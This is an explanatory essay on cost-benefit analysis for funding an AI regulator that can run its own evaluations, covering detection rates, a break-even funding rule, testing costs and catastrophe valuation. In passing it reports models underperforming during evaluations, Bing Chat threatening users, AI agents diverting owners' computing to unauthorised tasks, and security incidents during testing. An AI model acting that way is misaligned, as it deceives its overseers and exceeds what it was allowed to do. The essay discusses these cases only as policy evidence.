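# Cost-benefit analysis of a high-quality AI regulator under catastrophic risk

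## The decision and the basic calculation

Cost-benefit analysis compares the costs and benefits to society of a public measure, both measured in money. In AI policy, it can help a government decide whether to fund a regulator that can test the most capable AI systems itself. The disaster such a regulator might prevent would be enormous but may never happen.

A finance ministry has three options. It can fund no regulator and leave safety to developers, courts and the market. It can fund a cheap regulator, with a small staff that mostly reads developers' reports on their own systems. Or it can fund an expensive regulator, with the engineers, computing power and legal access to run its own evaluations, which test what a system can do, what it tends to do and what a determined user can get it to do.

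A ministry should estimate the cost of the first option, having no regulator, even though it appears free. In the United States, this option largely escapes analysis. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, points out that federal agencies decide which rules to propose before they work through the costs and benefits with a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. Nobody has to justify a decision to propose nothing. This does limited damage in car safety, because an established agency is already at work. For catastrophic risks, which Livermore takes to include advanced AI, inaction is the more likely mistake.

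The question comes from two bodies of work. Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and law professor, argued in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that governments could usefully apply cost-benefit analysis to events as extreme as asteroid strikes. According to Parson's review, *The Big One* (2007), he set aside superintelligent machines as a threat still decades of science away. In 2023, game theorists began to model AI regulators that choose how well to regulate.

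### Regulatory quality

Two probabilities describe how well a regulator performs. The detection rate is the probability that it judges an unsafe system or developer to be unsafe, and the false alarm rate is the probability that it judges a safe one to be unsafe. False alarms matter a good deal if dangerous systems are rare. Suppose a hundred systems come up for review and two are dangerous. A regulator with a 50% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate will on average catch one of the two dangerous systems and hold up about ten harmless ones.

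Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model regulators as choosing between two levels of quality. A high-quality regulator pays for better tools and talent, which improve its chance of catching a developer that neglects safety. A low-quality one saves the money and catches nobody. That zero detection rate is a simplification, and the 60% rate for high-quality regulators in the paper's main examples is an assumption. The model also has no false alarm rate, because its regulators never accuse a careful firm. A definition that a ministry can use has to cover both missed dangers and false alarms, so a high-quality regulator is one that spends more, detects danger more often and raises fewer false alarms.

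Zero is too low an estimate for a regulator that reads reports, but there are good reasons to expect a low figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes what developers know and outsiders do not, including their training data, the safety problems that came up and their models' results on internal tests. Developers keep much of this information private. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. A regulator that depends on their reports can find only the dangers that the reports reveal.

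Even the expensive regulator will miss some risks. According to the same review, models sometimes underperform during evaluations, and test scores predict real-world behaviour poorly.

### Why developers spend too little on safety

Developers bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. If they bore all of it, they would have reason to invest in the right amount of safety themselves, and the case for a regulator would be much weaker. The part they don't bear is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those whose decision causes it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of a vehicle whose safety failure injures pedestrians and other drivers as well as its occupants. The manufacturer may lose the occupants' future business, but it loses no sales by endangering pedestrians, because they aren't its customers.

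Courts could in principle close this gap by making the developer pay for all the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists several reasons why liability falls short. (Trout works for an AI underwriting company and favours an insurance mandate, but these reasons are standard in the economics of law.) One is judgment-proofness, which means that a firm cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has a system that might cause $1 trillion of damage. The firm can lose at most a tenth of that sum. A precaution worth $10 million to society is then worth at most $1 million to the firm, and if it costs $5 million, the firm has no financial reason to take it. The firm has even less to lose if it expects a government bailout.

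Competition adds to the problem. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the result as firms keeping the gains from speed while society carries the risk.

Markets supply some safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider can still underinvest, because its access fees capture only part of the value of its safety work. But the model covers everyday failures, such as toxic output or bad advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophes. One would expect markets to handle everyday failures best, since the people affected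 are often paying customers.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) offers a closer model for losses that hit everyone at once. Firms in this model hand computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to tasks the owners never authorised. A common loss becomes more likely as agents across the economy divert more capacity. Each investor allows for its own exposure to that loss but takes the probability as given, because no single investor can do much to change it. Investors therefore have no private reason to pay to reduce the probability.

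The right government response is less obvious. In Pinter's one-sector economy, firms can install too much AI capacity, and a small coordinated cut makes people better off. In a two-sector example, one sector installs too little. Pinter also took plausible parameter values from AI models, an exercise the paper describes as exploratory, and at the central values the common risk added little to diversion. The externality is a reason to consider a regulator, but it does not establish whether any particular regulator's benefits would exceed its costs.

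### The funding rule

Five quantities decide that.

- **P** is the probability of a catastrophe over a stated period if there is no regulator.
- **L** is the loss, in money, if the catastrophe happens. P × L is the expected harm.
- **e** is effectiveness, the fraction of expected harm that a given regulator removes.
- **K** is capacity cost, which is what the public and the industry pay to run the regulator and its evaluations.
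- **D** is delay and compliance cost: the benefits that society loses when the regulator delays or refuses safe systems, plus what developers spend to comply.

Without a regulator, society faces an expected loss of P × L. With one, it faces (1 − e) × P × L and also pays K + D. The regulator is worth funding when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

e × P × L > K + D

Dividing both sides by e gives the break-even harm, the level of expected harm at which benefits and costs are equal:

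break-even harm = (K + D) / e

The break-even form is often more useful because nobody can measure P for an AI catastrophe with confidence, but a ministry can estimate the right-hand side and then judge whether the expected harm plausibly exceeds it.

P, K and D must all cover the same period. Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, gives the example of flooding in New Orleans, whose probability the Army Corps of Engineers had estimated at 0.33% a year. Over thirty years that adds up to almost 10%. An analyst who compared the thirty-year probability with a one-year budget would overstate the benefit-cost ratio of flood defences nearly thirtyfold.

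Effectiveness, e, can differ from the detection rate. If a regulator detects a dangerous system but lacks the legal power to stop it, e is lower than the detection rate. If developers are more careful because they expect the regulator to catch them, e rises.

Leaving e out is a worse mistake, and Posner's 2004 book is an example. His "inverse cost-benefit analysis" divides current annual spending on a risk by the loss that the event would cause, which gives the annual probability at which that spending would make sense. If the true probability is much higher, the government should spend more. Posner put spending on asteroid defence at about $4 million a year. At his value of $2 million per life, a two-kilometre asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people would cost $3 quadrillion. The implied annual probability is about 1 in 800 million, while the actual estimate is about 1 in 250,000. Parson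 finds the conclusion persuasive in this case because the two probabilities are so far apart.

As a general rule it fails, because it contains nothing about whether the money works. Parson shows this with a little algebra. Let E be spending on prevention, and suppose that each 1% increase in E cuts the probability by about a%, so that P = k × E^(−a), where k is a constant. The level of spending that minimises the total of E and P × L satisfies:

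E / L = a × P

Posner's ratio is therefore right only when a equals 1. If extra spending barely reduces the risk, a is close to zero and so is the right budget, however large the loss. Likewise, an AI regulator that cannot find or stop dangerous systems is a waste of money even if the danger is severe.

The simple funding rule may somewhat understate what prevention is worth, because it values a dollar lost in a catastrophe the same as a dollar of ordinary public spending and considers only one catastrophe. Martin and Pindyck, in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that willingness to pay to eliminate one catastrophe rises when others are also possible. The others would leave people poorer, and poorer people value each remaining dollar more.

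### Upgrading from a cheap regulator to an expensive one

A government that already has a cheap regulator, or has committed itself to one, faces a narrower choice. Only the differences between the two regulators count:

(e_high − e_low) × P × L > (K_high − K_low) + (D_high − D_low)

This example uses illustrative numbers to show how the two rules work together. If the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year and the loss would be $1 trillion, the expected harm is $1 billion a year.

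| Per year (illustrative) | No regulator | Low quality | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity cost, K | $0 | $10 million | $200 million |
| Delay and compliance cost, D | $0 | $90 million | $100 million |
| Effectiveness, e | 0% | 5% | 40% |
| Harm avoided, e × P × L | $0 | $50 million | $400 million |
| Net benefit | $0 | −$50 million | $100 million |
| Break-even harm | n/a | $2 billion | $750 million |

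The cheap regulator costs society a third as much as the expensive one but is still the worse buy. It removes so little harm that it would break even only at an expected harm of $2 billion a year. Upgrading to the expensive one is well worth the cost because it avoids another $350 million of harm for another $200 million. The upgrade would break even at an expected harm of about $571 million.

The upgrade can pass its test even when the high-quality regulator is not worth funding. If expected harm were $650 million a year, the upgrade would pass because $650 million is more than $571 million, but the high-quality regulator would fail the funding rule, which requires $750 million. Moving from the cheap regulator to the expensive one would reduce society's losses, but having neither would reduce them further. The safe procedure is to calculate the net benefit of all three options and choose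 the option with the highest.

The effectiveness of the cheap regulator may also be below zero. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a model in which a weak safety requirement leads to less investment in safety than no requirement. If e_low were −5% in the example, the upgrade would avoid $450 million of harm instead of $350 million. Analysts should test for this possibility but not assume it by default. Tsoy did not find the effect in a model where the firms that use the AI compete with each other, and attributes the earlier result to a simpler set-up.

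Delay and compliance costs can fall as a regulator's quality rises, and this affects the upgrade calculation more than any other factor. A regulator that cannot tell safe systems from dangerous ones may hold up many safe ones to avoid a scandal. Better tests would let it clear them sooner. In the example, suppose the cheap regulator's delays and paperwork cost $300 million a year instead of $90 million. The upgrade would then add $190 million in capacity cost and save $200 million in delay and compliance. That is a net saving of $10 million a year before counting any avoided catastrophes, so the upgrade would be worthwhile however unlikely catastrophe was.

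The saving is not guaranteed, because thorough testing takes time and imposes its own costs on developers. Bova and colleagues also found that too high a detection rate can make firms cautious when society would gain from their taking the risk, which they call over-regulation. Their model includes no false alarms, so it cannot show whether reducing them would outweigh this effect. Even if the saving is real, it supports an upgrade only for a government that is going to have a regulator anyway. If catastrophe were almost impossible, the cheapest course in the example would be to abolish the regulator and save the whole $310 million.

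## Defining the options and counting their costs

Before a ministry can replace the illustrative figures above with real ones, it has to forecast what will happen if it spends no new money. That forecast is the baseline against which it measures the costs and benefits of every option.

### Fixing the baseline

Some testing usually exists already. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tests leading models before their release. Its budget for 2025/26 was £66 million, which its website gives as its yearly funding. DSIT (2025), then the institute's parent department, planned £60 million for each of the next four years "to maintain current operations". In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million but did not say what period it would cover (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

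The baseline for judging the new money is therefore £60 million a year. If the government spreads the money over three years, the annual budget rises to £100 million. If it spends it all in one year, the budget triples to £180 million and then drops back, which is a poor way to build a permanent staff.

The American baseline is mostly voluntary. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 directs agencies to develop a framework that lets developers show the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing. In September Trump asked leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact. His administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety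 are reporting to the White House* (2026).

Because of these arrangements, P should be estimated for a world in which companies still test their own models and the British institute still tests some of them. An analyst who estimates P for a world with no testing will credit the new regulator with preventing harm that others already prevent.

### The options

A public testing body examines models and reports its findings, but it cannot block a release. A licensing regulator can, because developers need its approval. The British institute is a testing body. In a parliamentary exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Her example does not show whether the institute missed the problem or found it and could not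 act. The first failure would call for better tests, but the second would call for legal powers, and more money for testing would do little to fix it.

A government can also require developers to hire private auditors. This takes much of the cost off the public budget, but it does not by itself make regulation cheaper for society, since K includes what the industry pays. The same is true of a public regulator that charges fees. Private auditors also have a conflict of interest if the companies they examine choose and pay them, because a lenient auditor is more likely to keep the contract.

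Compulsory insurance would make developers buy cover for the damage their systems might do. The insurer then has its own money at stake, so it may charge risky developers more, inspect them or refuse to cover them. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because a developer that will not pay for an accident has less reason to prevent it. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Those efforts sometimes fall short, and critics of the idea have documented insurers that underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged box-ticking.

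Trout's preferred insurance mandate would cover only catastrophic losses, encourage a specialised insurer or a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), and bar "pure captives" (insurers that a single developer sets up to insure itself). In a cost-benefit analysis, most of the premium is a transfer from developers to whoever suffers the damage, but the insurer's inspections and administration are real costs. An insurer will need much the same tests as a regulator to price the risk of a frontier model, so insurance does not remove the need to pay for evaluation.

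The cheapest option is process rules, which require developers to take steps such as registering their models, keeping records or reporting incidents, without setting a required level of safety. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments should begin by making evidence about AI risks easier to gather, because companies disclose it selectively. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. The paper responds to seventeen researchers who wanted strong evidence of risk before governments adopted policies that are hard to reverse. The two groups disagree mainly about expensive rules, since the seventeen researchers had themselves called for a registry and incident reporting, although they did not specify what regulators should do about either.

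Cheap rules can have a low break-even point even if they prevent little harm. Suppose a registry costs society $5 million a year and removes 1% of expected harm. It breaks even at an expected harm of $500 million a year, below the $750 million break-even point for the high-quality regulator in the earlier example. But at an expected harm of $1 billion a year, the registry's net benefit is only $5 million, compared with $100 million for the regulator. A government can also have both, since a regulator needs to know which models exist before it can test them.

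### When a public body should do the testing itself

Other industries divide this work between public and private bodies in different ways. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, nearly all of them American. It split each audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies did more of the work where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, where a company's claims were costly to check, and where the audit exposed sensitive information.

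In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only supervise the auditors. Radio devices are less dangerous than aircraft, and there are far too many kinds for a public body to test each one. The most capable AI models come from a few companies, so a public body could realistically test them all.

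On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in testing for the most serious risks, especially when the tests need access to a model's internal workings or involve information that could help an attacker. Under a public body's oversight, private firms could audit a company's governance and security and run tests that need only ordinary user access.

The recommendation is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Stein and colleagues record who does the auditing in each industry, but they do not measure whether the auditing works. They assume that a regime is effective when the auditor's strengths match the conditions of the industry. Their advice on security audits is the least convincing part, because they class these audits as sensitive. MeriTalk reported that Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government reviews, told an audience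 in November 2026 that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace those reviews. A government can grant clearances, but capacity costs money no matter who employs the testers.

### What capacity costs

The American centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ABC News puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

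Congress may increase this, but the reported amounts differ. A bill that the House Science Committee advanced in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. A later article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, describes a House AI bill with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. This may not be the same bill, since Obernolte was also working on a broader draft that would override many state AI laws. Authorising money only permits Congress to provide it later, so an analyst should keep $10 million in the baseline until Congress appropriates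 more.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for auditing, though they call their capacity figures rough approximations. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, so its £66 million comes to at most £660,000 for each of them, including computing, policy staff, research grants and all other costs. At that ratio, a regulator with 300 technical staff would cost just under £200 million a year. This is a rough guide, because some overheads would not triple with the staff, and pay might have to rise to attract that many specialists.

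The House bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" that the American centre could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment as well. If the cap stays, a larger budget might pay for more computing and more administrators, but not many more people who can test a model.

The AI Security Institute found that a fixed limit on computing can make a model look less capable than it is. When it gave leading models much more computing, they made substantial gains on its private cyber tasks, and newer models used the extra computing better than older ones. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. On a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the standard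 limit. Tasks that take a human expert longer also use more tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes.

A regulator looking for dangerous cyber capabilities can therefore expect its tests to become more expensive as models take on longer tasks. The institute warned in a briefing that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (summarised in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). This also changes the baseline, because a budget that stays at £60 million a year may pay for less thorough testing each year, so the detection rate could fall without any cut in funding.

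The price of a single evaluation is harder to establish than an institute's budget. Bowley, in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, calculates from the British institute's data that a human expert could carry out a simulated network attack more cheaply and reliably than Anthropic's Claude Mythos. He offers this as a reason to doubt the model's importance. If he is right, testing should also be expensive, because a tester who wants to see the model succeed must pay more than the expert would charge.

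A ministry can make its own estimate of an evaluation's cost by multiplying the number of tasks, the attempts per task, the tokens per attempt and the price per token. For illustration, 50 tasks with ten attempts each, at 100 million tokens per attempt and $10 per million tokens, would cost $500,000. With ten times as many tokens per attempt, it would cost $5 million.

Some of the computing a regulator uses may not appear in its budget. The British institute has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. Other researchers share these machines, so only part of that sum should be charged to the institute, but the hours it uses are unavailable to anyone else. Developers may also donate computing. According to HM Treasury, OpenAI and Anthropic will support a new British biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for their models. Such credits cost society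 what the developers spend to supply them, which is probably less than the list price. A regulator that relied on credits from the companies it regulates would also have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

Some questions require experiments on people. An uplift study, for example, gives one group access to an AI model and a second group only ordinary tools, then compares how well each performs a dangerous task or a harmless substitute for it. The cost depends heavily on how small an effect the regulator wants to detect. Suppose 10% of people succeed without the model. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power), a trial needs about 200 people in each group to detect a rise to 20%, and about 680 to detect a rise to 15%. At an illustrative $2,000 per participant for pay, supervision and laboratory time, the smaller trial costs $800,000 and the larger one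 $2.7 million.

**Secure facilities.** Staff who examine a model's internal workings or test its knowledge of weapons need security clearances and secure premises. Britain's planned biosecurity laboratory, which will cost £100 million, gives some idea of what a specialised laboratory can cost. Its cost does not belong in K because it will use AI to detect biological threats, not regulate AI models. A regulator that can borrow such a facility from a defence or health agency will need less new money, but the analyst should still count the value of any work the regulator displaces.

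### Compliance, delay and wrongful refusal

The regulator's budget also leaves out D, the costs it imposes on everyone else. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, shows where these costs come from. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the models the bill covers and information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

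Compliance costs include the engineers and lawyers who prepare this material. Developers already run safety tests for their own purposes, so only the additional work counts. The bill also covers substantially modified versions of a model, so a company that updates its models often would pay these costs many times a year. How often depends on how Commerce Department regulations define a substantial modification.

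The benefit people lose while waiting for a safe model usually differs from the developer's lost revenue, because some customers switch to a rival's model and lose little.

Wrongful refusal can do more harm than delay because it has no fixed end, and the loss continues until the regulator reverses its decision or another company offers something as good. It can also be hard to recognise. In June 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The commerce secretary lifted the ban after concluding that the company had addressed the government's concerns. The block may have been worth the loss to users if those concerns were sound, but if they were mistaken, it was a false alarm and the whole loss belongs in D.

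Under the American AI Security Act, the review would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. A developer would generally have to implement the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but if the government failed to finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway. The agency's capacity would therefore determine how long a review takes and whether the developer has to follow its recommendations. The table shows this with illustrative numbers, assuming that one review takes 900 specialist-days and that the work divides evenly among the specialists.

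| Specialists available (illustrative) | One model to review | Two models at once |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 days | 30 days |
| 30 | 30 days | 60 days |
| 20 | 45 days | 90 days needed; released at day 60 |
| 10 | 90 days needed; released at day 60 | 180 days needed; released at day 60 |

With ten specialists, the government would delay a model for two months and then allow its release without finishing the review. Society would bear the costs of the agency and the delay and get almost nothing in return. With sixty, the government would reach a binding decision in two weeks. In this example, a larger K reduces D and makes the regulator more effective. Adding staff can shorten the delay only so far, because some tests take a fixed time however many people work on them.

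Release by default keeps an understaffed agency from holding up safe models indefinitely, but it makes the law's benefits depend on later funding decisions. The bill assigns the reviews to the NSA, so an extra $100 million for CAISSI would not necessarily pay for any of them. To estimate the bill's cost, an analyst needs a staffing plan for the NSA that covers months when several companies release models.

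### Accidents during testing

Testing can cause harm. To find out whether a model can break into computer systems, an evaluator has to let it try, and the barriers around the test may fail. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. The British government's October budget included £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security (2026). The unit will also handle incidents that don't come from testing, so only part of its cost should be counted as a cost of testing.

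An analyst can estimate the cost of accidents by multiplying the number of tests by the probability of an accident per test and the average damage, and add the result to K. This estimate should include only additional accidents, because developers run dangerous tests even without a regulator, and accidents in those tests belong in the baseline. A public evaluator adds risk if it repeats a developer's test, but if it replaces the test with a better-contained version, it reduces risk and the accident cost is negative. Containment is one difference between a high-quality regulator and a cheap one, and a ministry that saves money on it may shift the cost to whoever owns the systems that a model breaks into.

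### When the money does not buy capacity

An organisation can lose much of its ability to regulate even if it keeps its budget. CAISI had three heads within four months of 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Collin Burns within days of his appointment after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him in April and resigned in July. According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, a department official described Fall's appointment as temporary from the start. The head of the centre's parent institute then took over as acting director and still held both jobs in November.

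The centre also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. ABC News reported both views, and neither side could yet point to a finding that had changed. Even if none has, outsiders cannot judge a testing body's detection rate if they never see its results.

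This lowers e but need not change K. A regulator without a settled leader may be slow to act, and one that answers to politicians may find a danger and not report it. An analyst can allow for this by multiplying e by the share of the period in which the regulator is likely to function properly. If the high-quality regulator in the earlier example functions in only three years out of four but its costs continue throughout, its average effectiveness falls from 40% to 30%, and the break-even harm rises from $750 million to $1 billion.

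Legal protections for the regulator's leadership and its right to publish cost little compared with staff and computing, so they may be among the best ways to raise e. They do not protect against every kind of disruption. In 2026 a new British government abolished DSIT, the AI Security Institute's parent department. According to Computer Weekly, the peer Lionel Tarassenko warned the House of Lords that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he equated with three generations of frontier models. The institute did have leaders in place, and its two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) at the end of November.

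## Valuing the catastrophe avoided

The other side of the funding rule is the expected harm, P × L. To calculate it, a ministry needs a probability, P, and a loss in money, L, both of which are much harder to estimate than a staffing budget.

### From deaths to dollars

Analysts usually price the deaths at a standard sum per life and add the economic damage:

L = (deaths × value of a statistical life) + economic loss

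The value of a statistical life is the sum governments use to price small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose a safety measure would cut each person's risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, and people would pay $1,000 each for it on average. Then 10,000 people would together pay $10 million to prevent about one death. US agencies now use similar values. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give the Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 as $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

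Researchers estimate the value either by asking people what they would pay for a small reduction in risk or by observing their behavior, such as the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. European agencies tend to use the first method and American agencies mainly use the second. Both methods measure how people trade money against small changes in risk, not what someone would pay to escape certain death.

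Economic loss includes damaged property, illness and the output that survivors lose. It should leave out the future earnings of the people who die, because the value of a statistical life already reflects that income. The $1 trillion loss in the earlier example could consist of 60,000 deaths, worth $600 billion at $10 million each, and $400 billion of economic damage.

The economic losses from a catastrophe can be larger than the value of the lives lost. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The estimate assumed 625,000 deaths, which would account for only $6.25 trillion even at $10 million each.

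### When everyone is at risk

The multiplication becomes harder to interpret when an event could kill a large share of the population. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). People could pay that over several years to protect perhaps forty more years of life. At a 10% risk, the same multiplication gives $1 million, which most people could never pay. For the deaths of all 340 million Americans, it gives $3.4 quadrillion, or about 110 years of US GDP.

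The standard $10 million value of a statistical life comes from what people pay to reduce small risks, which leaves them about as well off as before. If people gave up a third of their income for safety, each remaining dollar would matter more to them and they would pay less for the next reduction. But a regulator may change each person's risk only slightly, even if the catastrophe would kill everyone. A regulator that cut every American's risk of death over a decade by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $1,000 a person, or $340 billion. People could afford that, so the standard value is still a reasonable guide.

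It also treats extinction as the sum of individual deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, a published response to Jones, Chevalier (2025) doubts that societies value it this way and uses asteroid defence to show why. By her rough estimate, American efforts since 2015 have halved the risk of a devastating strike, which lowers the ten-year probability that an asteroid kills the US population by about 1 in 83,000. The programme cost at most $3 billion. If that was the most the country would pay, it valued each American life at about $750,000, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's calculation. The regulator above would then be worth about $26 billion instead of $340 billion.

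Low spending is weak evidence that people care little about extinction. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. She suggests that voters may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also free-ride, since a deflected asteroid protects every country, whether or not it paid. An analyst could use $750,000 as a pessimistic case, but it should not replace the standard value.

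### How likely is a catastrophe?

The best-known survey of AI researchers, published in 2024, had 2,778 respondents. Jones reports that their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, and that the mean was above 10%. Existential risk is the risk of an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. Shulman and Thornley collect several more estimates, including those of the philosopher Toby Ord, the researcher Joseph Carlsmith and the forecasting website Metaculus.

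| Source of estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers, 2022 survey (median) | AI causes human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | 5% |
| AI researchers, survey published in 2024 (median) | Existential catastrophe from AI | Varies with the question | 5% or 10% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | 10% |
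| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from AI | Before 2070 | Over 10% |
| Metaculus | World population falls by at least 10% within five years, from any cause | By 2100 | 33% |

An analyst cannot use these numbers directly as P. The Metaculus question covers every cause, and a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would meet its conditions. "Disempowerment" in the 2022 survey could leave everybody alive, so multiplying that 5% by the whole population would overstate the deaths. Using Ord's definition would understate them, because it excludes a disaster that killed billions if humanity eventually recovered.

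The risk in any decade depends on the period over which the catastrophe could happen. The survey answer of 5% is consistent with a risk that falls entirely in the next ten years and with one spread evenly over a century. The risk for the next decade is 5% in the first case and only about 0.5% in the second.

Forecasts of when AI will match or exceed human workers have also moved earlier. The 2022 survey gave an even chance of this by 2059. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports dates of 2047 from the survey published in 2024 and 2032 from Metaculus in April 2026. The definitions differ somewhat, but anyone who accepts the more recent forecasts should assign more of the risk to the coming decade.

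There are good reasons to doubt the surveys. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that, in an earlier survey, small changes to the questions changed researchers' answers implausibly. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, gives overconfidence and the influence of vivid examples as further reasons for doubt. He also quotes critics who object that people already worried about extinction funded and phrased the survey. The funding does not show that the answers are wrong. Their sensitivity to wording does show that they are imprecise, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. A ministry would do better to try several values of P, from well below 1% a decade to 5% or more, than to adopt one median.

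### The case without future generations

Some philosophers, known as longtermists, argue that governments should spend heavily to prevent extinction because extinction would also prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think that governments don't need this argument. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to assess a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

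They begin with Ord's estimates for the century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together, these give a 17% chance of a catastrophe, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion people would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next ten years.

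They then assume that the package would cut the risk of a catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At only $7 million per life, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year, as if all the benefit arrived at the end of the decade, reduces it to $646 billion. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion, so it passes a cost-benefit test. It still passes if the analysis counts only people already alive, because they would receive about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion.

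Ord's probabilities barely affect the benefit, which depends on the reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend that figure with a thought experiment. They imagine a very large number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. Ord's probabilities help the reader decide whether this judgment is believable.

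On their conservative assumptions, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.062 percentage points. That is only one-thirtieth of the risk if the risk is 1.85% a decade, but a third of it if the true risk is a tenth as large, and a reduction of a third is much harder to believe. They prefer more generous estimates, with a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate. The benefits are then more than 20 times the cost, but most of the increase comes from the larger assumed reduction.

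The AI part of the package needs a much smaller reduction in risk to break even. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. By their method, that spending breaks even if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, or roughly 0.15% of Ord's AI risk for a decade. If Ord's estimate is ten times too high, the spending would still only have to remove 1.5% of the actual risk. But the money would mostly pay for research, which doesn't delay products. A regulator also imposes delay and compliance costs, D, which the package doesn't include.

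Shulman and Thornley give two reasons for limiting the far future's role in government decisions. One is that voters would not accept what the longtermist argument implies. If the loss of future lives is overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice by people alive today would be worthwhile for a tiny reduction in extinction risk.

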